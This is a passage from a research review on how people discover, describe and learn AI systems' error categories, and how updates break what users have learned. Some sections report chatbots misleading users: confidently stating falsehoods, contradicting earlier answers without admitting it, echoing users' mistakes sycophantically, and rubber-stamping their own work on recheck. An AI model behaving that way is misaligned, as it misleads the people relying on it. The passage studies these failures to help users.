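A simpler method is to show a language model the errors and ask what they have in common. Stringham and colleagues compared this with more elaborate methods, using the labels that came with test questions to identify known error categories. One test set had 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with one of 49 skills. The researchers counted a skill as a known category if its error ratio was at least 0.5, but excluded one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier. GPT-4o had one such category, which covered 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 had five, which covered 37.6%. The remaining errors may still follow a pattern that doesn't match any single skill on the list.

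They then tested four ways of recovering the known categories:

- *Direct prompting* gave GPT-4o all the questions that the model under test had got wrong and asked for their shared properties.
- *D5* gave GPT-4o both the wrong and the right cases and asked how they differed.
- *IntegrAI* grouped the questions by their embeddings, had a language model describe each group, and refined the description using similar questions from outside the group.
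- *Mapper graphs* built a network of overlapping groups and merged neighbours when this improved the balance of coverage and error ratio.

Another model, o3-mini, rated how well the descriptions matched each known category, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Each category's score was the rating of its best match. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Model and questions | Known categories | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
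| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics exams | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5, health exams | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting did best overall, averaging about 3.6 across all seven combinations of model and questions, compared with 2.9 for IntegrAI. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, even when the researchers gave it the model's reasoning. Stringham and colleagues read the descriptions and found that those scoring 4 usually had enough detail to be useful, while those scoring 3 often left out something important and could mislead people.

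The highest scores, 4.47 and 4.53, are less impressive than they look because every subject in the mathematics exams was a known category, so a method could score well just by listing the subjects.

The scores also don't penalise false categories. A method that produced one correct category and nine false ones would score the same as a method that produced only the correct one. Direct prompting is especially prone to producing false categories, because the language model is shown only errors. If half of the errors are on word problems, it may propose "word problems" as a category even if half of the correct answers were on word problems too.

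### Asking people to describe errors and look for more

People can often say what was unusual about a case that a system got wrong, even if the data has no label for it. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, tried this with a model that detects whether someone in a photo is wearing glasses. The model was over 99% accurate on its test set. Crowdsourced workers looked at photos it had got wrong and wrote a sentence about why they thought it had failed. One blamed rimless, reflective glasses.

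The workers wrote 163 of these reports. A tool called Deblinder picked out the common phrases and arranged them on a map by meaning, with "frames" near "rims" and "hat" near "helmet". Ten people with experience of building AI models then used the map to propose categories. Seven proposed glasses with thin, clear or no rims, five proposed dark or tinted lenses, and four proposed faces with something covering the eyes. Three weren't sure how specific to be, including one who couldn't decide between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face".

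The researchers then collected 673 photos of people with clear glasses or partly covered faces and added them to the model's training data. At almost every training set size, these photos helped more than 644 ordinary photos of people with and without glasses. So at least some of the proposed categories probably reflected real gaps in the original data.

Failure reports are useful only when people can see that the system is wrong and have some idea why. For example, Cabrera and colleagues expect the reports to work poorly for financial data, where most people wouldn't recognise an unusual case.

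People can also search for errors by writing tests. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, offered a method for doing this systematically. CheckList gives testers a list of language abilities, such as coping with negation, names, typing errors and the order of events. For each ability, it suggests up to three kinds of test. With a program that judges whether a comment is positive or negative, they might look like this:

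- *A simple case with a known answer.* The program shouldn't classify "The food is not poor" as negative.
- *A change that shouldn't matter.* Replacing one city with another in a message to an airline should leave the result the same.
- *A change with a known direction.* Adding "You are lame" shouldn't make a message more positive.

Testers can produce hundreds of sentences at once by writing a template with gaps for the verb and the noun. Google's commercial service misjudged 54% of sentences like "The food is not poor". When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon failed 90% to 100% of the time.

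These services date from 2019 and 2020, so their failures are weak evidence about current models, but the list of abilities may still help people find categories. Eighteen people with experience of language software spent up to two hours testing a model that detects whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without guidance found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with the list found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. People without the list tested about three abilities, while the others tested seven or eight.

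In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) had a language model suggest tests, because writing them by hand is slow. Their tool, AdaTest, runs dozens of suggestions through the system being tested and shows the tester the ones closest to failing. The tester keeps the sensible ones, which the language model then uses as examples for its next suggestions. In one case, the system classified "This is not good" as not positive with complete confidence. A few rounds of suggestions later, the tests included "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the system classified as positive with 94% confidence.

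Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. People without a technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a tool in which they had to write the tests themselves. The experts found many failures even in topics where the earlier CheckList tests had failure rates of 0% to 4%. For example, the system correctly judged "I really liked this place" as positive but called "I really like this place" neutral.

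Failing to find more errors is therefore weak evidence that there are none. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) gives another example. A newer tool, CoDev, revealed more bugs than AdaTest had, although the AdaTest testers had continued until failures became hard to find.

People may also find more serious weaknesses than automatic grouping does. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that fetches images matching a tester's description and suggests further descriptions to try. Models failed two to three times as often on the groups of images that testers found with the tool as on those found by automatic grouping.

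### Reading real conversations

Records of ordinary conversations can show errors that testers didn't look for and users didn't notice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations between volunteers and ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of them. In 79% of those conversations, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12%, the user reacted to the failure, for example by correcting the chatbot, and in 9%, the user reacted to some problems but missed others.

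The 79% partly reflects how people used the chatbot. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they couldn't complain in a later one. In longer conversations, users didn't signal 50% of the failures. A user who says nothing may still have noticed the error and decided to look elsewhere.

Potts and Sudhof sorted these failures into eight types, which they call archetypes. A conversation can belong to more than one.

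| Archetype | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| The confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
| The silent mismatch | The chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different request, and neither side notices |
| The drift | The conversation loses touch with the user's original goal |
| The death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the chatbot keeps giving much the same reply |
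| The contradiction unravel | The chatbot contradicts an earlier statement without admitting the change |
| The walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unsolved and doesn't say why |
| The partial recovery | The chatbot or the user corrects an error, but the user still doesn't get everything they needed |
| The mystery failure | The conversation fails for no reason that fits the other types |

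The two researchers developed the list of error categories by reading conversations, including 100 that they both reviewed, guided by provisional labels from an earlier Claude model. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label 1,000 conversations, compare their disagreements and refine their instructions. The walkaway was the most common type, followed by the silent mismatch and the confidence trap. Only 10 conversations were mystery failures, so the list seems fairly complete, at least as the AI models applied it.

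A user can recognise some of these types during a conversation. Someone who has corrected a chatbot three times and received the same reply can tell that they are in a death spiral. But a user in a confidence trap cannot recognise it, because the definition requires them to accept the false answer. None of the types lets anyone predict a failure before asking, since a conversation belongs to a type only once it has failed.

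The links between failure types and subjects are more useful for prediction. The silent mismatch was especially associated with creative writing, and the confidence trap with subjects that depend on facts. Users were most likely to react to a failure in software development, where many are experts and can check whether the code works.

To see whether the results still applied, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the same messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Some problems almost vanished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wandered off topic, while the original chatbot did so in 74 of the 2,000 replies. But Sonnet 4.6 gave people more than they had asked for in 28% of its replies, up from 17%.

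The most common types of failure were still the walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap. Potts and Sudhof also report that most failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because the replay had no users to react to the new answers. Another weakness is that Claude Opus 4.6 judged all the replies, including its own.

A single user can also compile a list of error categories. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) describes 22 error patterns from more than 660 hours of legal research with Claude. In one, which Beyer calls prior decay, instructions from early in a conversation gradually lose influence as it grows longer. In another, the chatbot confirms its earlier work when asked to recheck it. Both are easy to understand, and users can watch for the circumstances that trigger them.

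However, Beyer's list comes from one person, one project and one family of models. Beyer also predicted five cases in which one pattern would lead to another, but hadn't seen any of them happen. Beyer acknowledges that others need to test the patterns before anyone adopts them as a standard.

### How often are the descriptions true?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), tested whether people draw true conclusions from the groups that slice discovery programs produce. They used a model that detects objects in everyday photos and focused on five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, picked out groups of photos in which the model often missed the object. The researchers also made comparison groups by choosing missed objects at random.

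The participants were 15 computer science students who knew something about machine learning. Each saw 20 photos from each of 12 groups, with a red border around every error. For each group, they described where they thought the model did badly and marked the photos that fitted their description. For example, three people who saw the same group all concluded that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza.

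This produced 180 descriptions. To check one, the researchers ranked photos of the object by how well they matched the description, then went through the best matches by hand and kept up to 40 that fitted. They counted the description as true if the model's accuracy on these photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on photos of that object in general. For 44 descriptions, they found fewer than 15 photos that fitted, so the results for truth cover only the other 136.

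| How the group was chosen | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 | Descriptions that were true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. About half of the descriptions were false overall, and more than a quarter were false even with Domino.

Participants had no good way of telling which of their descriptions were true. For the two programs, the number of photos in a group that a description fitted had almost no correlation with whether it was true (0.06, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were true, compared with 61% of all the descriptions from these programs.

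People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants looked at each group. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups from the two programs, and all different for 30%.

### Why a description can fit the errors and still be false

The programs look for groups with many errors, so the photos they display can give a false impression of how well the model does on similar photos. Suppose a model looks for the stop signs in 2,000 photos, one in each, and misses 10% of them. Snow appears in 200 of the 2,000 photos, and the model misses 20 of those signs, which is also 10%. If a program groups these 20 photos together, a viewer will see snow and a missed sign in every one. "Stop signs in snow" describes the group accurately, but the model finds the other 180 signs in snow, so it does no worse there than in the rest of the photos.

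The same thing can happen without a slice discovery program. Cabrera and colleagues point out that failure reports come only from cases where the model was wrong. A large number of reports about clear glasses therefore doesn't show that the model is wrong more often on clear glasses than on dark ones, because nobody reports the photos it gets right. A user may likewise remember a chatbot's three wrong answers about tax and forget thirty right ones.

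The remedy is to test a category on new cases that fit its description, chosen without checking whether the model gets them wrong. In the example, a tester would collect new photos of stop signs in snow and then run the model on all of them. With 40 such photos, the model should miss about four, and the tester would see that snow makes no difference.

The cases have to be fresh because the original ones helped to suggest the category. If the tester's 40 photos included the 20 errors the program had displayed, the model would fail on at least half of the 40, and the false category would seem true. Johnson and colleagues didn't fully avoid this problem, since they checked the descriptions on the same collection of photos that the programs had searched. Some of their "true" descriptions may have done well partly because the check included the errors that suggested them.

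The tester also needs enough cases. Suppose a model finds an object in 70% of all photos, and does equally well on photos that fit a certain description. With 15 photos that fit the description, there is a 5% chance that the model finds the object in fewer than half of them, and the description then passes a test for a 20-point drop by luck. With 40 photos, the chance is about 0.2%. The number of photos matters most when people test many descriptions. If they tested 100 descriptions that make no difference, with 15 photos each, about five would pass by luck.

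CheckList's templates satisfy much of this rule. For example, a tester who decides to examine negation writes a template and counts how many of the resulting sentences the system gets wrong, so the description of the category determines which cases are tested. By contrast, AdaTest deliberately shows people the suggestions closest to failing. It can show that a system sometimes fails on polite complaints about food, but not how often. To measure the failure rate, the tester would have to write a new set of these complaints and count every result.

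Fresh cases should also resemble those users will meet. Two research models that failed many of CheckList's simple negation tests were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences with negation in a set of film reviews. Tests built from templates can isolate a weakness that matters less in ordinary writing, where other words often make the meaning clear.

When people check an error category, they tend to look for more examples that support it. Johnson and colleagues note that most existing tools encourage this, because they fetch the cases most similar to the ones that suggested the category. They propose that tools should look for counterexamples instead. Someone who suspects that a chatbot can't count overlapping objects could ask the tool for photos of overlapping objects that the chatbot counted correctly. If there are plenty, the category is probably too broad.

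New cases can show that a category predicts errors, but not why. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that a model might fail on photos of clear glasses because the people in them happen to wear their glasses low. Deblinder lets a developer test this by editing a photo, for instance by darkening the frames, and running the model again. If the model still misses the glasses, their colour probably wasn't the reason. "Clear glasses" could still be a good category for a user, as long as people with clear glasses keep wearing them low.

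### Do different people apply a category in the same way?

A tester can use a description to choose cases only if people broadly agree on which cases fit it. Otherwise, the error rate will depend on who chooses the cases. Researchers therefore have two or more people, or AI models, label the same cases separately and compare their labels.

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but for a rare category this can be high even if the labels are almost useless. Two people who never use a label agree 100% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

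κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the two agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each applied the label at random, but as often as they actually do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In a test on 10,000 of the conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, their two AI models agreed 94% of the time on whether a conversation was a drift, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32. Suppose, to roughly match these figures, that each model labels 46 out of 1,000 conversations as drifts, and that 16 of these are the same. Each model would then label 30 that the other doesn't, so they would disagree on 60 conversations and agree on 94%. They would agree on about 91% by chance alone, because both leave most conversations unlabelled.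 Of the 76 conversations that at least one model labelled as a drift, they would agree on only 16.

The two models agreed on the confidence trap label 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92. But they were given only a short report that listed signals such as "factual error" or "user corrects AI", which the same two models and a third had compiled beforehand. When they labelled from the conversations themselves, kappa fell to 0.51 for the confidence trap and from 0.81 to 0.16 for the walkaway. Much of the agreement therefore came from giving both models the same summary.

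Comparing a model's labels with a person's is more informative than comparing two models' labels, because two models can make the same mistakes about what counts as a false answer and still have a high kappa. Stringham and colleagues compared o3-mini's ratings with those of a human judge and found a weighted kappa of 0.84, a measure that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. This supports their comparison of methods, although the human judge rated only the descriptions from direct prompting.

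For a category that people are meant to use, the most important agreement is among ordinary users who see only the question. Potts and Sudhof's figures don't measure this, because AI models applied the labels after the conversation was over. To test "counting overlapping objects", for example, researchers could show several people the same photos and ask which ones fit the category, before anyone had seen the chatbot's answers.

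## Can people be taught error categories, and does it help?

People may agree on which photos fit a category but still not think of the category when they have a question of their own. To test whether teaching helps, researchers have told people about a system's weaknesses, or had them infer them from examples, and then observed how they handled further cases. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers counted as success.

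### Hits, false alarms and final answers

When an AI system rarely makes errors, how often a person correctly predicts whether it will succeed is a misleading measure of their ability to predict failures, because someone who never expects an error still scores highly.

It is more informative to count *hits*, the errors a person flags in advance, separately from *false alarms*, the right answers they flag by mistake. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, and three people decide which ones to flag:

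| | Hits, out of 10 errors | False alarms, out of 90 right answers | Correct predictions, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Flags 20 questions at random | 2 | 18 | 74 |
| Flags 20 questions using a category | 6 | 14 | 82 |

The person with the category makes fewer correct predictions than the one who flags nothing, but could catch six errors by checking 20 answers.

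Researchers often combine the two rates into a single number, *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who flags at random has a d′ of 0, and the person who knows the category has a d′ of about 1.3.

Without a measure like this, a lesson that only makes people more suspicious can look like a success. Suppose a lesson raises someone's hit rate from 40% to 60% and their false-alarm rate from 10% to 22%. Their d′ stays at about 1.03, so they are no better at telling errors from right answers. Yet their share of correct predictions rises from 65% to 69% on a test where half the answers are wrong, and falls from 85% to 76% on a test where a tenth are wrong.

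Many studies measure the accuracy of the human-AI team rather than how well people predict the AI's errors. Team accuracy can stay flat or even fall when people get better at predicting errors, because a user who rejects a doubtful answer may be even less likely than the AI to find the right one.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, argue that people need to compare an AI system's chance of being right with their own. They estimated each person's chance by inferring decision rules from a few of that person's judgements, letting the person correct the rules, and checking how accurate the rules were on similar past cases. In an experiment with 293 people, those who got help based on both estimates trusted the AI more appropriately than those who saw only its confidence, and team performance improved.

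A user may also have no alternative to the system. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues studied 452 people in a public museum. Those who didn't know both languages often relied too much on machine translations, partly for that reason.

### Three early teaching experiments

In the first of these experiments, from *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), people worked out the categories for themselves. They answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could press a button to let an AI system answer instead. The researchers sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as soccer and music, and simulated the AI system so that it was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

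The taught group of 50 people worked through nine examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the system's answer, two contrasting questions and a list of typical words from similar passages. They then wrote a lesson about when to trust the system, and their lessons stayed on screen during a test of 15 new questions. An untaught group of 50 took only the test but, unlike the taught group, could see the system's answers during it.

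Scores, out of 100, measured how closely the words of each final answer matched the correct one. The taught group averaged 58.2 and the untaught group 57.6. The untaught group had extra help, so the lesson may have been more useful than this small difference suggests.

Half of the taught group wrote the right lessons. Another 14 people wrote lessons that focused on the wrong feature or were too broad or narrow. For example, one wrote "AI is good at people" when it was good only at a specific group, such as musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. Those who wrote the right lessons scored 62.8 on the test, and the others scored 53.5. But people who write good lessons may also be better at answering questions, so the lessons may not have caused the whole gap.

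Even the people who wrote the right lessons often didn't follow them. The system was always right or always wrong on a given topic, so they could have handed over only questions it would get right, at least on the nine topics they had studied. But they scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed over. Choosing at random would have given about 47, since the system was right on 7 of the 15 questions.

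The next experiment, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, made the task much easier by showing a written description beside every case it applied to, so participants didn't have to discover the category, remember it or recognise the cases in it. The 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake, classified satellite photos, or identified birds. For each task, about 25 people worked alone, 25 had advice from a simulated AI, and 25 had both the advice and the descriptions. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one weak category and one of five in another. A description might give the AI's accuracy on a type of review as 20%.

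With reviews and birds, people who had the advice and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people who had only the advice. With satellite photos, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, and neither kind of help made a significant difference.

The clearest benefit came with two species of woodpecker. People could tell them apart fairly well without the AI, did worse when they saw its advice, and recovered when they also saw the warning.

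The warnings on reviews didn't help people with the cases the warnings described, even though there were only two possible answers. If advice is right 20% of the time, someone who always chooses the opposite is right 80% of the time, even if they know nothing about hotel reviews. The researchers think participants didn't know whether to override the advice. An instruction such as "choose the opposite answer" might have worked better than an accuracy figure.

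The descriptions also seem to have led people to follow the AI more often on the other 20 cases, where it was nearly always right. Team accuracy can therefore rise even if people get no better at handling the categories where the AI is weak.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people about the errors of real models, using program-generated descriptions. In each part of the lesson, participants tried one case, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read a description of similar cases with advice to use or ignore the AI on them. Cases they had got wrong came up again at the end.

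In one task, people decided whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light, with advice from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with advice from GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct. Each group had about 50 people.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
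| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lesson | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after the lesson | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, no lesson but a recommendation beside each relevant case | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lesson improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, but made no difference on the exam questions.

It isn't clear that the descriptions produced the gain on traffic lights. Another group that practised on examples with feedback but saw no descriptions scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two taught groups has a standard error of about 1.9, so it could easily be due to chance.

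Everyone, including the people without a lesson, read a card that listed the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photo, including 62% on photos with one to four traffic lights and 86% on photos with none. These figures were true, but participants couldn't use them to predict an error without already knowing whether the photo contained a traffic light, which was the question they had to answer.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the result on exam questions. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than the participants, which left them few chances to improve on its answers. Some of its explanations also indicated that it couldn't answer, for instance because the question didn't specify which president, so people could spot some likely errors without a lesson.

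### Do people predict errors better after a lesson?

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the exam-question experiment had failed partly because it measured team accuracy. They reused its questions and its descriptions of GPT-3.5, but asked participants whether they would use AI for each question rather than asking them to answer it. Participants chose yes, no or uncertain, and gave a reason.

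Each of the 20 participants did this for 20 questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised applying them with feedback, and repeated the same 20 questions without feedback.

Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants. The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 a large effect. A gain this size would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0009). Participants without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, while those with one gained 11. The lowest score after the lesson was only 25%.

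The results varied widely by subject. Scores rose in nine subjects, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The table shows some of these results.

| Subject | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
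| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

All but one of the subjects that improved appeared by name in the descriptions, and none of those that got worse did. Stringham and colleagues think participants matched questions from the subjects that got worse to the wrong descriptions. One description said the model tended to succeed on questions related to sociology, and participants may have counted moral scenarios as sociology. They expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral questions before the lesson, but on only 3 afterwards. They may also have treated machine learning and statistics as "questions related to math", where the lesson had told them to expect failure.

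A description could reduce such mistakes by naming the nearest cases it doesn't cover, such as "sociology, but not moral dilemmas". Its writers would first have to find out which cases people confuse, perhaps by asking a few people to sort questions before the lesson is final.

### How much of the improvement came from the lesson?

The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without a lesson in between, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Participants got no feedback on their test answers, so repetition alone may not have helped much. But by the second round they understood the task better and had already thought about every question.

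The scoring also favoured people who had taken the lesson. Stringham and colleagues marked a choice as correct if it was the right option "based on the onboarding", their term for the lesson. They added five questions that fitted none of the descriptions, and the correct response was to recognise this. Participants couldn't have done so before they saw the descriptions, and their score on these questions rose from 0% to 63%.

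If these were five of the 20 questions, as seems likely from the numbers, they added about 16 points to the average score (63 × 5/20). The average gain for the whole group was between 11 and 20 points, so much of it may come from participants learning when to answer "uncertain", which is useful but not the same as foreseeing errors.

The results by subject are better evidence that the lesson changed people's expectations. Repetition can't easily explain why participants became much more trusting on moral scenarios and much less trusting on machine learning. They seem to have acted on the descriptions, including where the descriptions didn't apply.

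The participants were also unusual, because they were doctoral students in language technology and the students' friends. Stringham and colleagues had first tried paid crowdworkers, but some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task. After rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted the answers of only two out of six people. The students and their friends may have tried harder than strangers would, although each received $15 whatever their score.

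With only 20 participants, the measured effect of 0.88 is compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.4. GPT-3.5 was also wrong far more often on such questions than current models are, so its weak spots were unusually easy to find.

### Learning that carries over to new tasks

Some studies from 2026 come closer to a proper test, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new material. In the speech translation experiment by Han and colleagues, nobody taught participants any categories, but they could learn from the results across 16 different passages. A correct answer earned up to 12 points. In a four-sentence passage, replacing one sentence with a professional translation reduced this maximum to 9, and replacing two reduced it to 6. Participants lost 6 points if they missed a translation error that led to a wrong answer.

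Participants learned most quickly to deal with incomplete or unnatural English and with words the system had misheard. They had the most trouble with errors related to topic. The system did worse on passages about sport than on those about science, but participants made little use of this, even though they knew every passage would be about one or the other. Han and colleagues think it was hard to recognise the topic without a label. People may therefore need to be told about topic categories, but the experiment didn't test this.

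The researchers also gave some participants extra help, with 15 people in each group:

| | Correct answers | Average final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 65% | 47 |
| Transcript of the French speech | 68% | 50 |
| Highlights on likely errors | 70% | 39 |

People who saw highlights got the most answers right but had the lowest score. They tended to replace any sentence that contained a highlight, which caught more of the errors that mattered but also produced many false alarms. Judged only by the share of correct answers, highlights would have looked like the best kind of help.

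Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave 13- to 15-year-olds a two-hour workshop on how language models work and why they make mistakes. The pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a satisfactory response, testing it and improving it. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The final sample had 76 of these pupils and a control group of 40 from classes that had no workshop.

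Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils could use the prompt or write their own. Rejecting a poor prompt therefore counts as a hit, and rejecting a good one as a false alarm.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected a poor prompt | 33% | 49% |
| Rejected a good prompt | 21% | 26% |
| Average d′ | 0.28 | 0.53 |

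The workshop group rejected significantly more of the poor prompts. But the difference in d′ could be due to chance, so the pupils may have become more critical of prompts in general without getting much better at telling good ones from bad.

After using a poor prompt, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for those who had not. They also scored slightly higher on the science problems (11.4 points out of 20, compared with 10.3). The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as ability in science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

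Other short courses have been less successful. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru, who found that a brief AI literacy lesson did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

People can also use knowledge of an error category to make the error less likely. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants did this before and after a lesson on either general prompting or prompting to address sycophancy. When users' mistakes appeared in the AI's responses, both the advice and the final rankings got worse. After the lesson, the AI copied people's incorrect rankings less directly and its advice improved, although some of their mistakes still carried over.

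This is some evidence that people can use a lesson about a cause of error. But the researchers measured the quality of the advice and the rankings, so their results don't show whether participants could predict when the AI would go along with a mistake.

### A more decisive experiment

An experiment testing whether error categories help would need to separate their effect from the effects of practice and general caution. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups. The first would study examples of a model's successes and failures, with feedback and descriptions of the error categories. The second would get the same examples and feedback without the descriptions. The third would have no lesson. Comparing the first two groups would show what the descriptions add.

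All three groups would then see new questions and estimate the chance that a current model gets each one wrong. Some questions would fit a category, others would only resemble one, as moral scenarios resemble sociology, and the rest would be unrelated. The researchers would run the model on each question many times beforehand, so that one lucky answer didn't distort the results. They would score the estimates against the model's actual errors rather than the lesson's advice.

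Payment should reward accurate estimates. One suitable rule is

payment in cents = 10 × (1 − (*p* − *x*)²)

Here *p* is the stated chance of an error, and *x* is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. People earn the most on average by stating what they believe. If the chance of an error is 30%, someone who says "30%" earns an average of 7.9 cents, while someone who says "0%" earns 7.0.

In a separate part of the test, participants would give final answers and could pay for an expert's answer. This would show whether better predictions lead to better decisions when people have an alternative to the AI. A few weeks later, everyone would take another test with new questions and no reminder of the lesson.

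Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one by Stringham and colleagues. Researchers need about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. They need about 175 in each to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which may be more realistic when the comparison group has also practised with feedback. If three in ten participants don't come back for the later test, each group would have to start with about 250 to end with 175.

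## Do the categories hold when the system changes?

Someone who learns where an AI system goes wrong is learning about one version of it. When the developer replaces that version, some of the old errors may disappear, and the user then wastes effort checking for them. New errors can do more harm, because they may appear in cases the user has stopped checking.

### When a better system makes a worse partner

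In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied such updates with the assembly-line game in which Marvin advises workers on defective objects. Each worker played 150 rounds. For the first 75, Marvin was right 80% of the time and erred on objects with two particular features, such as blue squares. Its accuracy then rose to 85%. For some workers, it now erred on only part of the old category, such as small blue squares, while for others it began to err on objects it had previously got right.

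Workers did better after the update if Marvin made no new kinds of error. If it made new kinds, they earned less than workers whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn a new error boundary.

The game's payoffs show how this can happen. A worker gains 4 cents for accepting good advice, loses 16 cents for accepting bad advice, and gets nothing for overriding. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and Marvin is wrong about all of them and nothing else. A worker who has learned this overrides Marvin on blue squares and accepts its advice on everything else. After the update, Marvin is wrong about only 15 objects in 100.

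| | Earnings per 100 objects |
| --- | --- |
| Before the update | $3.20 |
| After it, old rule, errors still all on blue squares | $3.20 |
| After it, old rule, errors all on other objects | $0.20 |
| After it, once the worker has learned the new errors | $3.40 |

When the system changes and makes new errors on other objects, a worker who still follows the old rule earns 3 cents less per object than before. A worker who learns the new boundary eventually earns 0.2 cents more per object than before. They therefore need to judge 15 objects by the new boundary to make up for each one they judged by the old rule.

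Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits what users have learned with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In the example, the old version was right about 80 objects. If all 15 errors are new, the updated version is right about 65 of those, so the score is 65/80, or 0.81. If all the errors are on blue squares, the score is 1.

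A high score doesn't guarantee that an update is harmless. In another of their examples, a doctor has learned to trust a readmission predictor on elderly patients. The developer raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version errs on the elderly. Suppose all its errors are on elderly patients whom the old version got right. Out of 100 patients, the old version got 95 right and the new one still gets 93 of those right, a score of 0.98. If only 10 of the 100 patients are elderly, the new version is wrong on a fifth of the patients for whom the doctor has learned to trust it. The score is bound to be high when the new version rarely errs, so for an accurate system, knowing where the new errors are is more useful.

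Bansal and colleagues also define a narrower kind of compatibility that counts only cases where a particular user trusts the system. New errors in other cases don't hurt that user, who wouldn't have accepted the system's advice there.

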